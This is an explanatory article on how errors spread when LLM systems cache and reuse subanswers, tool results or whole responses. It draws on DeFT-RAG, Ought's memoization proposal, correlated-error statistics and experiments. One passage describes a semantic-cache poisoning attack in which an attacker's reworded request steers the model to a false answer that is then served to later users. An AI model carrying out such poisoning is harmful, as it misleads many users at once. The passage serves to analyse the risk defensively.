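# How errors spread when stored subanswers are reused across many decomposed queries

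## How decomposed questions come to share stored answers

Question decomposition means splitting a hard question into smaller ones, answering those, and combining the results. A question answered this way is called a decomposed query, the smaller questions are subquestions, and their answers are subanswers. Many AI systems built on large language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots) decompose questions because a single search often misses a fact that the question never mentions. Some systems also store their subanswers and reuse them when a later query needs the same fact. This saves work, but it also means that one bad stored answer can end up in many final answers.

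### Splitting a question and keeping the pieces

The question "Which city is home to the maker of Barton Premium Blend?" is about an American whiskey, and there may be no single document that answers it. A system can split it into two subquestions. The first is who makes the whiskey, and the subanswer is Sazerac Company. The second is which city Sazerac has its headquarters in, and the subanswer is New Orleans. The system needs the first subanswer to write the second subquestion, so a mistake about the maker would make it search for the wrong company's headquarters.

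The example comes from *DeFT-RAG* (Kang and Li, 2026), which describes a system that retrieves passages from a document collection and has a language model answer from them. The system generates one subquestion at a time and retrieves ten passages for it. A smaller "decision model", which gives probabilities for yes/no questions, picks out the relevant passages. The language model then answers the subquestion in a few words, and the system stores the subquestion and its answer in a table. It repeats these steps until the decision model classifies the table as sufficient to answer the original question, up to a limit of six steps.

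A cache stores earlier results so that a program can reuse them. Each result is stored with a key. When a new subquestion comes up, the program does a lookup, which compares the subquestion with the stored keys. If a key matches, the lookup is a hit, and the program returns the stored result with no further work. If no key matches, the lookup is a miss, and the program works out the answer as usual and stores it with a new key.

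DeFT-RAG looks up stored answers by the text of the subquestion. It first looks for a stored subquestion with the same wording, ignoring capitals and punctuation. If there is none, it takes the five most similar stored subquestions, and the decision model estimates the probability that each one means the same as the new one. Reuse requires a probability of at least 0.8, whereas 0.5 is enough to count a passage as relevant. Kang and Li set the stricter threshold by hand because "a wrongly reused answer carries an error into another question". They fine-tuned the decision model for its other tasks but not for this one, so avoiding wrong reuse depends heavily on that threshold.

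Sazerac makes the whiskeys Barton Premium Blend and Blanton's. Queries about the two start differently, but both lead to the subquestion "In which city is the headquarters of Sazerac Company located?", so the stored answer, New Orleans, can be reused. In a run of 1,000 benchmark questions, stored answers were reused this way for nearly a quarter of all subquestions.

Reuse only works if the subquestion names everything it asks about. Within one query, "Where was the author born?" is clear because the previous step has just supplied the author. In a shared cache, only the text of the key remains. Two unrelated queries could both produce that sentence, and a lookup would match them word for word and give one author's birthplace to the other query. Kang and Li therefore want subquestions like "Where does the North Sea meet the Atlantic?", which names the sea where a person in conversation might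 say "that sea". In their same-meaning test, they also instruct the decision model to reject a pair if either question refers to something without naming it. The word-for-word stage has no such test, so it depends on the language model having named everything when it wrote the subquestion.

A subquestion can be too vague to identify a single answer. In one run, the model first asked "Who sent naval ships to the body of water that joins the Atlantic?" and got the answer "Caesar". That was right for the original query, which concerned the English Channel, but many other bodies of water join the Atlantic. A cache that stores every answered subquestion would keep "Caesar" under that vague key.

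### Ought's proposal to memoize the human

In AI alignment, the field of making AI systems do what people intend, the idea of reusing subanswers goes back at least to Ought, a non-profit research organisation. In 2018 Ought was working on "factored cognition", which explored how much difficult thinking people can break into small, separate, written steps. Ought hoped to train AI systems on steps that people would endorse, so that good answers would come from reasoning someone could inspect. Systems are usually trained on whether their final answers score well, which leaves their reasoning unsupervised.

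In Ought's set-up, a person gets a workspace containing one question and has perhaps fifteen minutes to work on it. They can reply or ask subquestions, each of which goes to someone else with a fresh workspace. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* works through the example of 351 × 5019. The person given this question asks for 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019, gets back 1,505,700 and 250,950, and then asks for the sum of these and 5019, which is 1,761,669.

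Decomposition takes a lot of work. If every workspace asks two subquestions, each extra level doubles the number of workspaces, so *n* levels need on the order of 2^*n* of them. The overhead is large even on small problems. In Ought's late 2018 experiments, reading-comprehension questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours with decomposition, or roughly twelve times as long.

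In its 2018 talk on factored cognition, Ought proposed to "memoize the human". Programmers memoize a function by saving its outputs so that it never has to process the same input twice. In Ought's proposal, the function is a person. Before showing someone a workspace, the program checks whether anyone has already seen an identical one, and if so, it repeats the action that person took. This could save a lot of work, because decomposition produces many repeated questions, such as whether a list is empty or what its first item is.

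Reuse grows further when people act on data they have not looked at. A workspace can refer to a list by a pointer, a label that the person may open or leave closed. If the person picks an action without opening it, Ought noted, the program can repeat that action for every value the label could stand for. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, tested the extent of this reuse with a prototype called Affable. He evaluated two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, and the recorded actions were then enough to evaluate all later expressions automatically. Elkins checked the learned behaviour by reading it as code. If one of those recorded actions had been wrong, the program would have repeated the mistake across much the same range of expressions.

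Ought put caching outside the scope of its taxonomy, which covers what decomposition could achieve if human labour were unlimited. Ought does warn that one wrong intermediate response can spoil the overall answer if the people who use it are careless, and that more calls to people create more chances for one of them to fail. It also sketches a way to mark affected workspaces as stale. Arithmetic results do not go out of date, but facts looked up on Google or Wikipedia can. Ought thought it probably acceptable to treat the world as fixed for such lookups as long as the information changes slowly compared with the time it takes to solve the problem. That condition is much harder to meet when a cache serves new queries for months.

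### What systems store today

Identical workspaces are a narrow target, and current systems reuse results at several other points in their work:

- DeFT-RAG stores subanswers, each under a subquestion that should make sense on its own.
- Zhai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ToolCaching*, store the results of calls to outside tools such as search or weather services, after finding that over 40% of the calls in a film-recommendation dataset were repeats.
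- Whole responses are what the caches described by Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, return when a new request resembles an old one, and AWS Bedrock, Microsoft Azure and Alibaba Higress all offer this.
- A model's worked solution can become a stored program, as when Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *CPU-ARC*, turn its reasoning about one problem into code that runs again on new numbers.
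- Couturier, Mastorakis and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Caching of Contextual Summaries for Efficient Question-Answering with Language Models*, keep the summary of a document that a model wrote for one question and reuse it for similar questions.
- *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) and *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) deal with agent memories, records of earlier tasks that an AI agent retrieves as guidance for new ones.

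Prefix caching is common, but it does not belong on the list. It reuses a model's internal calculations when two prompts begin with the same text, and it does not change the output, as Shah (2026) points out in *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

Some stored entries reach users more directly than others. A whole-response cache sends the stored text straight to the user. A subanswer passes through one more model call, which might catch an absurd answer, but DeFT-RAG's final prompt restricts the model to the facts in the table, leaving little room for correction. With stored programs, Belcak and colleagues try the cache first and use the full model if the lookup misses or the program raises an error, so a program that runs without an error but returns a wrong number would not trigger the fallback.

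The reach of an entry is the number of final answers that used it, directly or through other entries. Stored programs are a clear example of indirect use, because they find and call smaller stored functions by description. Many programs can depend on one faulty function, and a reviewer who repairs that function repairs all of them at once.

### Four ways an entry does harm

The simplest kind of bad cache entry is an answer that was wrong when it was stored. Zhang and colleagues imagine a cache that stores the Matterhorn, instead of Mont Blanc, as the tallest mountain in the Alps. Someone who asks which mountain is the tallest there gets the wrong answer, and stricter matching would not help because the question already matches perfectly.

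An entry can also be right and go to the wrong question, which is a false hit. The risk is greatest in a semantic cache, one that accepts a new query if it is similar enough in meaning to a stored key. Such a cache converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. Write *E*(*k*) for the embedding of the key and *E*(*q*) for that of the new query. The cache serves the entry when

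cos(*E*(*k*), *E*(*q*)) ≥ τ,

where the cosine measures how nearly the two embeddings point in the same direction and τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. What the user needs is something else, namely that the stored answer fully satisfies the new query. Zhang and colleagues call this cache-hit validity. For a given key, let *A* be the set of queries that the threshold accepts and *V* the set for which the stored answer is valid. In an ideal cache the two sets coincide, and bad hits are the queries in *A* but outside *V*. (For the Matterhorn entry, even the key itself falls outside *V*.)

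No choice of τ is guaranteed to fix this. If an invalid query scores at least as high as a valid one, any threshold that accepts the valid query also accepts the invalid one. Such pairs are common because adding a small constraint can change the answer while barely changing the embedding. For example, "the tallest mountain in the Alps" and "the tallest mountain in the Swiss Alps" look very similar but have different answers.

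A stale entry was right when stored and has since become wrong. According to Zhai and colleagues, encyclopedia lookups may stay correct for weeks, while financial data and sensor readings can expire within seconds. Naming every entity in the subquestion does not prevent staleness, because a company's name doesn't include a date. Sazerac, for example, moved its principal office to Louisville, Kentucky, in 2009, and the Kentucky Cabinet for Economic Development (2022) puts its headquarters in Jefferson County, which contains Louisville. The benchmark that Kang and Li used gives New Orleans as the correct answer. The entry used as the example of safe reuse is therefore either correct or years out of date, depending on the date and on what "headquarters" means.

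Finally, an entry may be poisoned, meaning that an attacker caused the system to store or serve it. The attack that Zhang and colleagues analyse needs no access to the cache's storage. The attacker sends an ordinary request that combines a rewording of the target question with extra text that pushes the model towards a false answer. The cache stores the result and returns it when a later user asks the plain question, because the two requests are similar enough to match. This is a false hit, since the stored answer may be just what the attacker's full request called for. But because it is deliberate, the attacker can target a question that many people ask, whereas accidental errors affect popular and unpopular questions alike.

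### One wrong headquarters, three later questions

In the headquarters example, Kang and Li also ran Self-Ask, an earlier decomposition method, and it made a mistake. The question was when the city where Barton Premium Blend's manufacturer has its headquarters elected its first black mayor, and the benchmark answer is the 1970s. Self-Ask never identified the manufacturer, took Bardstown, Kentucky, as the city, and answered "Information not available". It may have chosen Bardstown because there is a Barton distillery there, according to the Kentucky Cabinet for Economic Development. Self-Ask discards its subanswers once a question is finished, so the mistake affected only that query.

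Suppose a system with a shared cache makes the same mistake and stores Bardstown as the city of Sazerac's headquarters. (We follow the benchmark in treating New Orleans as correct.) Three people later ask about other Sazerac brands. Each time, the system correctly identifies the maker, looks up its headquarters, and retrieves the wrong city from the cache.

| Later question | Final answer with New Orleans stored | Final answer with Bardstown stored |
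|---|---|---|
| Is the city where Blanton's maker has its headquarters larger than Baton Rouge? | Yes | No |
| When did the city where Fireball's maker has its headquarters elect its first black mayor? | 1970s | Probably no answer |
| Is the city where Eagle Rare's maker has its headquarters south of Chicago? | Yes | Yes |

The Blanton's user gets a confident wrong answer and has no particular reason to doubt it. The Fireball query fails visibly, much as Self-Ask did. The Eagle Rare answer is still correct because both cities lie south of Chicago. The entry has a reach of three, or four counting the query that created it, and it spoils two of the three later answers. Reach is an upper limit on the damage, which depends on how each query uses the subanswer.

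Without the cache, the system would have searched for the headquarters three more times. Each search would have been another chance to find a better passage, and someone might have corrected the documents in the meantime. The searches would not have been independent, because the same model reading the same documents could easily make the same mistake, especially on an identically worded subquestion. With the cache, all three queries depend on whatever the first search returned.

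Whether the error creates more bad entries depends on how the system words its keys. In the Blanton's query, the next subquestion would be something like "What is the population of Bardstown?", and the answer stored under that key would be true. Because the key names the town, the original entry remains the only false one, and later entries are correct but about the wrong town. With coarser keys, like Self-Ask's follow-up "What city is the headquarters of Barton Premium Blend's manufacturer located in?", a cache could end up holding a separate wrong entry for each brand. A cache of whole responses would hold a wrong entry for each response the error affected. Correcting the original entry would leave all of these in place.

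## What probability theory says about one shared error

In the simplest model, a system that reuses stored subanswers has the same expected number of wrong answers as one without a cache, but its wrong answers all occur together. If the cache holds the wrong headquarters, for example, several users get a wrong answer.

### The same average with a wider spread

Suppose 1,000 queries need the same subanswer, and the system has a 1% chance of getting it wrong each time it computes it. Assume for now that a final answer is wrong exactly when its subanswer is wrong. Without a cache, the system computes the subanswer 1,000 times. If those computations are independent, 10 final answers are wrong on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.1, so the count usually falls between 4 and 16.

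With a cache, the system works out the subanswer once and reuses it 999 times. There is a 99% chance that none of the 1,000 answers is wrong and a 1% chance that all of them are. The average number of wrong answers is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 99.5.

To see why, let *X*ᵢ be 1 if query *i* gets a wrong answer and 0 if it doesn't, let *e* be the probability of an error, and let *W* be the total number of wrong answers among *n* queries. Averages add up whether or not the errors are related, so the expected value of *W* is *ne* with or without a cache. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, does depend on how the errors are related. Each query contributes *e*(1−*e*). Each of the *n*(*n*−1) ordered pairs of queries contributes *c*·*e*(1−*e*), where *c* is the correlation between their errors. The sum is

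Var(*W*) = *n*·*e*(1−*e*)[1 + (*n*−1)*c*].

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for the share of a group of AI agents that answer correctly. In the example, the variance is 9.9 when errors are independent (*c* = 0) and 9,900 with reuse (*c* = 1).

An operator who cares only about the long-run share of wrong answers can ignore this difference, but it matters a great deal if 1,000 simultaneous failures are much worse than 10 failures on each of 100 occasions. Errors that share a cause are also easier to notice. If errors are independent at 1%, someone who carefully checks 50 of the 1,000 answers has about a 60% chance of finding no error. If the shared entry is wrong, the first answer they check will reveal it.

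Real caches hold many entries, and some serve far more queries than others. If entry *j* serves *r*ⱼ queries and the entries go wrong independently, the variance is *e*(1−*e*) times the sum of the *r*ⱼ². Spreading the 1,000 queries evenly over 100 entries gives a standard deviation of about 10. If one entry serves 500 queries and the other 500 each have their own entry, the standard deviation is about 50, nearly all of it from the popular entry.

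Reuse by itself lowers the average failure rate in one case, when a query needs the same subanswer several times and a single mistake is enough to ruin it. If each computation has a 1% chance of error, ten independent computations include at least one error 9.6% of the time, while ten uses of one stored result fail only 1% of the time. Coinciding errors help here because they all fall on a query that one error would have ruined anyway.

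### Models that repeat their own mistakes

Fresh answers from the same model are rarely independent. Liu (2026) measured this in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, using three small language models on two yes/no tasks, one of which was judging whether two questions are duplicates. Each model answered 8,192 examples per task five times at each of three temperatures (settings that control how random a model's output is). The correlation between being right on one call and on another about the same example ranged from 0.23 to 0.98.

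The highest figure came from Qwen2.5-7B at a low temperature. Its first two answers were both wrong on 1,272 examples, and exactly one was wrong on 51. More randomness can reduce such repetition, but it can also lower accuracy. When Liu raised the temperature of Llama 3.1-8B from 0.2 to 2.0 on the duplicate-question task, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.23 and single-call accuracy fell from 65% to 60%.

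In the 1,000-query example, fresh computations with a correlation of 0.23 already give a standard deviation of about 48. With a correlation of 0.98 they give 98.5, almost the same as the 99.5 from reuse. These values are only a rough guide to factual subquestions with 1% error, because Liu's models were wrong on 16% to 40% of examples. Still, reuse clearly adds the most clustering when a model makes a mistake occasionally, and very little when it makes the same mistake every time.

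Larger models don't necessarily avoid repeating errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions a model had answered wrongly and sampled 15 more answers to each. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Across Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If that pattern holds for newer models, a growing share of the remaining errors would recur even without a cache.

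*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found similar repetition across people running the same tests. On 28% of the distinct cases from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every person who ran it. Some of those questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key, so 28% probably overstates how often the model itself was at fault.

### Why three reads of one entry are not three votes

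A common remedy for occasional mistakes is to compute an answer three times and take the majority. If the computations are independent and each is wrong with probability *e*, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3*e*²(1−*e*) + *e*³.

If three independent answers each have an error rate *e* of 1%, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. Reading one cache entry three times gives three identical votes, so the error rate stays at 1%.

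A system can do this by accident. According to *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (Dai, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a typical cache, such as the one in the popular LangChain framework, stores one response per prompt. A voting program that sends the same prompt three times would get the same answer each time and record a unanimous vote. Retries break too, because the cache returns the failed answer again.

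Dai and colleagues built Mnimi, a cache that stores a list of separately generated responses for each prompt. The programmer decides whether a request starts again from the top of the list or takes the next unused response. They tested it on SpecFix, a tool that repairs ambiguous programming problems. SpecFix needs the same sample programs each time it scores a particular problem description, but a new idea each time it attempts a repair. Mnimi provided both, and a full rerun from the cache needed no new responses. Because the responses are generated separately, a single query can still take a real majority vote among them. But if later queries replay the same three responses, they all get the same result, and if the majority was wrong, they all use the wrong answer.

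A cache can also distort the measurements that would reveal the problem. In a small test with 128 mathematics problems, Liu repeated each generated answer in a block of three. The first two calls then always agreed, so Liu's method gave a single exact forecast of voting accuracy, which was off by up to 0.78 percentage points.

Even without a cache, correlation weakens voting. Liu derived the best and worst results that three votes can give when only the error rate and the correlation are known. Writing *g* = *e*(1−*e*)(1−*c*), the error rate after the vote lies between

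*e* − *g*[1 − 2*e*(1−*c*)] and *e* − *g*[2(1−*e*)(1−*c*) − 1].

For a single-call error rate of 1%, the formulas give these values:

| Correlation between calls | Lowest error after three votes | Highest error after three votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 0.23 | 0.25% | 0.60% |
| 0.50 | 0.51% | 1.00% |
| 0.98 | 0.98% | 1.02% |
| 1 (one entry read three times) | 1% | 1% |

*Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability of a situation in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If a model always gets the same 1% of subquestions wrong and the rest right, a million votes still leave an error rate of 1%. The paper also shows that the vote share of *n* voters with correlation *c* concentrates as sharply as that of *n*/(1+(*n*−1)*c*) independent voters, a number that never exceeds 1/*c*. At a correlation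 of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent by this measure to about ten independent ones.

A second opinion from a different model should help, but the evidence on how much is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found much more overlap on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The 87% isn't directly comparable to the 9.6%, because it counts only models that had already failed, and they had just a few wrong options to choose from. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found shared errors, especially between accurate models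 and between models from the same developer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine models from seven families was worth about two independent votes. A different model is still a better checker than another sample from the same one, but an operator shouldn't count each additional model as a full extra vote.

### Reliability amplification and the memoized human

This problem matters for Ought's plan to memoize the human. Ought was building on a proposal by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano to combine many calls to a weak agent into a stronger one. If each call independently goes wrong 1% of the time and any bad call spoils the result, a combination of ten calls is bad about 9.6% of the time. Combining ten of those combinations raises the figure to 63%.

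Christiano therefore proposed a second procedure in 2016, reliability amplification, which turns an agent that usually works into a more reliable one. In the simplest version, three copies of the agent discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then approves any proposals it finds acceptable, and the system picks at random among the most approved. The hope is that two good agents can outvote one bad one, so that a failure needs two bad agents and has a probability on the order of *e*².

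If this works as well as an ideal three-way vote, it removes more errors than combining calls adds. Voting cuts a 1% error rate to 0.03%, and combining ten calls brings it back up to 0.3%. Another round of voting and combining gives about 0.03%, so the error rate now shrinks with each layer.

A simple memo table would undo this. Three agents with identical workspaces would all get the one recorded action, so the vote would be unanimous and errors would grow from layer to layer as before. Ought recognised that reliability has to be amplified along with capability, but did not work out how to combine this with caching. Voting and caching can be combined if the table keeps several separately obtained actions for each workspace, as Mnimi does for prompts, or if the system votes first and stores only the winning action.

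Voting also relies on failures being rare on every input. If the agent fails 60% of the time on some question, a three-way vote fails 65% of the time. Voting is harder in Christiano's scheme than in arithmetic because there may be many acceptable actions. Good agents may propose different ones, so they must be able to recognise each other's proposals as good.

### What raises the average

The expected number of wrong answers stays the same only if using a stored answer is as likely to go wrong as computing a new one. Caches break that condition in several ways.

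False hits add to the errors from wrong entries. If 1% of entries are wrong and, independently, 2% of hits go to the wrong question, about 3% of the answers served are wrong. *CacheSpec* (2026), which tests a system that stores programs for recurring types of question, reports 175 wrong outputs in one experiment, 135 of them after a cache hit. Many involved a finance formula for which some questions expected an answer like 0.05 and others one like 5.3, so a program that was right for one question was wrong for another. These counts don't show that hits were riskier than misses, because that depends on how many of each there were. *Beyond Query Similarity* (2026) points to research on a less obvious kind of false hit, in which the new query resembles the old one but the earlier conversation has changed its meaning.

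A stored entry becomes more likely to be wrong as it ages, because the fact it records can change. Suppose an entry has a 1% chance of being wrong when stored, and the fact has a 0.5% chance of changing each month. After a year, the chance that the entry is wrong is 1 − 0.99 × 0.995¹², or about 6.8%. The chance of error for a fresh computation would remain near 1% if its sources were current.

Attackers break a different assumption, that an entry's chance of being wrong is unrelated to how many queries use it. If one entry serves 500 of the 1,000 queries, a single successful attack on it makes half of the answers wrong.

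Storing a conclusion drawn from a bad subanswer doesn't by itself raise the average number of errors, because a fresh computation would also sometimes start from a bad subanswer. The average rises if someone corrects the bad subanswer but leaves the conclusions drawn from it in the cache. It also rises if bad entries make the system worse at tasks it would otherwise have done well, for example when an agent copies a poor solution from its memory.

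*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model of this second effect within one chain of reasoning. (This Liu is not the one who measured repeated calls.) If a step with no earlier errors fails with probability *q*, and each earlier step adds a fraction *k* of its own failure probability to every later step, then step *t* fails with probability of about *q*(1+*k*)^(*t*−1). With *q* = 1% and *k* = 0.1, this reaches about 6% by step 20. The formula is only an illustration, since Liu and colleagues did not fit it to data and it assumes that errors add up linearly and never fade.

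### Sharing the cost of a check

There is also a good argument that reuse can make answers more accurate, because checking a stored subanswer benefits every query that uses it. In the 1,000-query example, a three-way vote on every fresh computation would take 3,000 computations, while voting once before storing the result takes only three. If the votes are independent, the expected number of wrong answers falls from 10 to about 0.3. The remaining risk is still concentrated in the stored result, with a 0.03% chance that all 1,000 answers are wrong.

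Three computations are also far fewer than the 1,000 that a system without a cache would need, so there is plenty left to pay for a stronger model, a search of better sources or a human reviewer. Let *m* be the share of wrong entries that a check misses, and let *x* be the extra error rate from false hits, staleness and attacks. Reuse then gives a lower average error than unchecked fresh computation if roughly

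*me* + *x* < *e*.

With *e* = 1% and a check that misses 10% of wrong entries, reuse comes out ahead as long as *x* is below 0.9%.

This seems right for popular entries, provided that the operator uses the savings for checks. People usually install caches to save money and time, and an operator who keeps all the savings gets the added risks without the added accuracy. An entry with a reach of two saves only one computation, which isn't enough for a three-way vote. Since nobody knows an entry's reach when it is stored, a system could wait until the third use before running the vote, but this would leave the first few users unprotected.

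Checking before storage also does little about *x*, because false hits and staleness arise after the check. Some of the savings would have to go toward checking individual hits and rechecking old entries. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, 2026) treats the total as an error budget, a maximum share of queries that may receive a wrong cached answer. If the model that checks an entry misses the same errors as the model that wrote it, *m* could be close to 1 for exactly the errors that matter most.

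### How accurate the checks must be in a long chain

When each result feeds into the next, missed errors accumulate even if they are rare. Liu and colleagues analyse a task with *N* steps. At each step, the model generates a candidate result from the results accepted so far, and a check accepts or rejects it. The system keeps the first candidate that passes and moves to the next step. After a rejection, it tries again from the same point, and it abandons the task if *R* attempts at the same step all fail.

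Let ρ be the highest probability that a single attempt is rejected, and α the highest probability that an accepted result is wrong. Both apply at any point where all the results so far are correct. The chance that at least one of *R* attempts passes is at least 1−ρ^*R*, and the chance that the accepted result is correct is at least 1−α. Multiplying over all the steps gives

P(every step is correct) ≥ [(1−ρ^*R*)(1−α)]^*N*.

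The steps don't have to be independent of one another, because the two limits hold whatever correct results came before.

More retries make it more likely that some result passes the check, but they don't make accepted results more accurate. Suppose each attempt at a step is rejected with probability ρ and produces a wrong result that passes with probability *w*. The probability that the first accepted result comes on attempt *r* and is wrong is ρ^(*r*−1)·*w*. Summing over *R* attempts gives *w*(1−ρ^*R*)/(1−ρ). Dividing by 1−ρ^*R*, the probability that any attempt passes, gives an error rate among accepted results of *w*/(1−ρ), which doesn't depend on *R*. For example, if a check rejects half of all attempts and 1% of attempts give wrong results that pass, 2% of accepted results are wrong, whether the system allows one attempt or twenty. To make accepted results more accurate, the operator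 needs a better model or a better check.

This leads to a strict requirement. To guarantee that the whole chain is correct with probability 1−δ using a limited number of retries, α must satisfy

α < 1 − (1−δ)^(1/*N*).

For a 100-step chain to be fully correct 95% of the time, the share of accepted results that are wrong can be at most about 0.0005, or one in roughly 1,950. If 1% of accepted results were wrong, the chain would be fully correct only 37% of the time, even with unlimited retries. These are worst-case figures, and a system that detects and corrects its earlier mistakes could do better.

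The number of attempts is less of an obstacle. Liu and colleagues give a made-up example with 100 steps, up to 12 attempts per step, a 50% rejection rate and an α of 0.0002. The whole chain is correct with a probability of over 95.6%, and the expected number of attempts is below 200, although the limit allows 1,200. They also prove that the expected number is at worst on the order of *N* + *NR*/log(*N*+1), even if a wrong result causes nearly everything after it to be rejected. A system that gets stuck this way soon runs out of attempts and stops.

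If several independent checks must all approve a result, adding checks lets fewer wrong results through but also rejects more correct ones, and the total work grows faster than *N* log *N*. Requiring only a majority keeps the work at about *N* log *N*, as long as each check is right more than half the time on both correct and incorrect results. Both calculations assume that the checks make independent mistakes, and the evidence on repeated errors gives good reason to doubt that.

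The theorem also assumes that each retry is independent of the last and has the same chances of success. It therefore doesn't cover a model that learns from a rejection or a cache that returns the rejected candidate again. Liu and colleagues' experiments use a different procedure and don't test the guarantee.

Most importantly, the theorem covers a single chain of steps, where accepted results are used only later in the same task. It doesn't cover a cache shared across queries, which can also return false hits and stale entries. Even an α good enough for a 100-step chain leaves errors in a large cache. At an error rate of 0.0005, a cache of 10,000 accepted entries would contain about five wrong ones on average. The harm they do depends on their reach, which the bound doesn't include.

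## Experiments that reuse subanswers and count the errors

Two research groups have run large tests of reusing stored results and reported how many final answers were wrong. Both found that reuse barely changed average accuracy. Neither set out to measure how many answers a single bad stored result can spoil, although one group's error counts come fairly close to showing this.

### DeFT-RAG's run of 1,000 questions

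Kang and Li tested DeFT-RAG's shared cache on 1,000 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions each need two to four facts. The system answered them in order. When a subquestion matched no stored one in wording or meaning, the system answered it as usual and stored the subquestion and its answer without checking whether the answer was right.

The cache supplied the answers to 23.1% of subquestions. Calls to the language model fell by only 12.9%, because a cached answer replaces the call that answers a subquestion but not the call that writes it. Accuracy was 64.2% with reuse and 62.9% without. Kang and Li conclude that earlier answers "can be safely reused for later ones".

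This is a reasonable statement about the average. Kang and Li compared the runs with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the questions that one run got right and the other got wrong, and got *p* = 0.18. A net gain of 13 questions gives that *p*-value only if about 80 verdicts changed, about 47 from wrong to right and about 34 from right to wrong. The 95% range for the effect then runs from a loss of about half a percentage point to a gain of about three.

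The cache may not have caused all of the 34 or so answers that went from right to wrong. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) found that two identical runs of gpt-4o-mini, the model Kang and Li used, disagreed on about 15% of verdicts in a different set of tasks. Even if the cache did cause most of the 34 errors, up to 34 entries could have spoiled one answer each, or three entries could have spoiled about eleven each. Average accuracy would be the same in both cases.

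A single run also can't show how much the damage varies. If the questions were in another order, each shared subquestion would come up first in a different query, and that query's answer would be stored. The *p*-value has a related weakness, because McNemar's test assumes independence even between questions that share a stored entry.

Final accuracy is a poor guide to what is in the cache. In one run without reuse, DeFT-RAG was asked which film has the older director, *Airheads* or *Return to Cabin by the Lake*. It found both directors and both birth dates but did not detect that this was enough to answer, ran out of steps and named the wrong film. All four subanswers would have been good cache entries. But when the model misreads a correct passage, the misreading becomes a cache entry. Kang and Li list such misreadings among the main causes of error on another benchmark.

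DeFT-RAG has one safeguard that might catch a bad entry. Kang and Li trained the decision model to reject a table of subanswers if one of them is wrong, so the system may keep searching instead of stopping. However, the language model can't ask the same subquestion twice in one query, and a reworded version might well match the same bad entry. MuSiQue includes the correct answer to every step, so grading the stored subanswers and counting the hits on each wrong one would be fairly easy.

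### Where CacheSpec's errors came from

*CacheSpec* breaks its errors down further. The system sorts similar requests into groups. Once a group has three requests, a large model writes a program for that type of question and lists the variables the program needs. A small model then extracts those variables from three validation requests, and the system runs the program on each. If at least two of the three results pass, the system stores the program for later requests in the group.

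This is a lenient test. If the validation requests are independent, it works like a majority vote of three, so a program that is right half the time passes half the time, and one that is right 80% of the time passes about 90% of the time. After a failure, the large model tries again with notes on what went wrong, which gives poor programs more chances. The system also validates against outputs it recorded earlier, so a mistake the large model makes consistently could pass.

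In the main error count, CacheSpec processed 2,446 finance questions and gave 175 wrong answers. It was wrong on 135 of 2,273 hits (5.9%) and 40 of 173 misses (23.1%). At face value, working out a new answer was about four times as likely to produce an error as reusing a program.

The comparison is unfair to new answers, though, because misses are not a random sample of requests. Some come from groups for which no program passed validation, and these are probably harder. The pattern across shorter runs supports this. Each run started with an empty cache and used the first part of the same shuffled list, and the published percentages give these counts:

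| Requests in the run | Wrong hits | Wrong misses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 of 25 (4%) | 5 of 75 (7%) |
| 250 | 12 of 159 (8%) | 6 of 91 (7%) |
| 500 | 20 of 389 (5%) | 14 of 111 (13%) |
| 1,000 | 49 of 873 (6%) | 22 of 127 (17%) |
| 1,500 | 138 of 1,362 (10%) | 15 of 138 (11%) |
| 2,000 | 122 of 1,817 (7%) | 32 of 183 (17%) |
| 2,446 | 135 of 2,273 (6%) | 40 of 173 (23%) |

In the two shortest runs, many requests missed only because they came before the system had stored a program, and hits and misses were wrong at similar rates. In most of the longer runs, a larger share of the misses were wrong, as expected if the remaining misses were the difficult requests. It is fairer to compare CacheSpec with a system that writes a new program for every request. On the finance questions, that system was right 94.69% of the time and CacheSpec 94.19%, a difference of about 12 answers.

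The run of 1,500 requests had 138 wrong hits, while the run of 2,000, which included the same 1,500, had only 122. The two runs must have handled some of the shared requests differently. The most likely reason is that the shorter run stored a worse program for a common type of question, though *CacheSpec* doesn't identify the cause. Errors that share a stored program would produce this kind of variation between runs.

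The formula with the mixed decimal and percentage answers, the capital asset pricing model (CAPM) for the expected return on an investment, accounted for 91 of the 175 errors. Of these 91, 62 came from hits and 29 from misses, so CAPM also caused most of the 40 errors on misses. New answers evidently had the same problem, so reuse was not the only cause.

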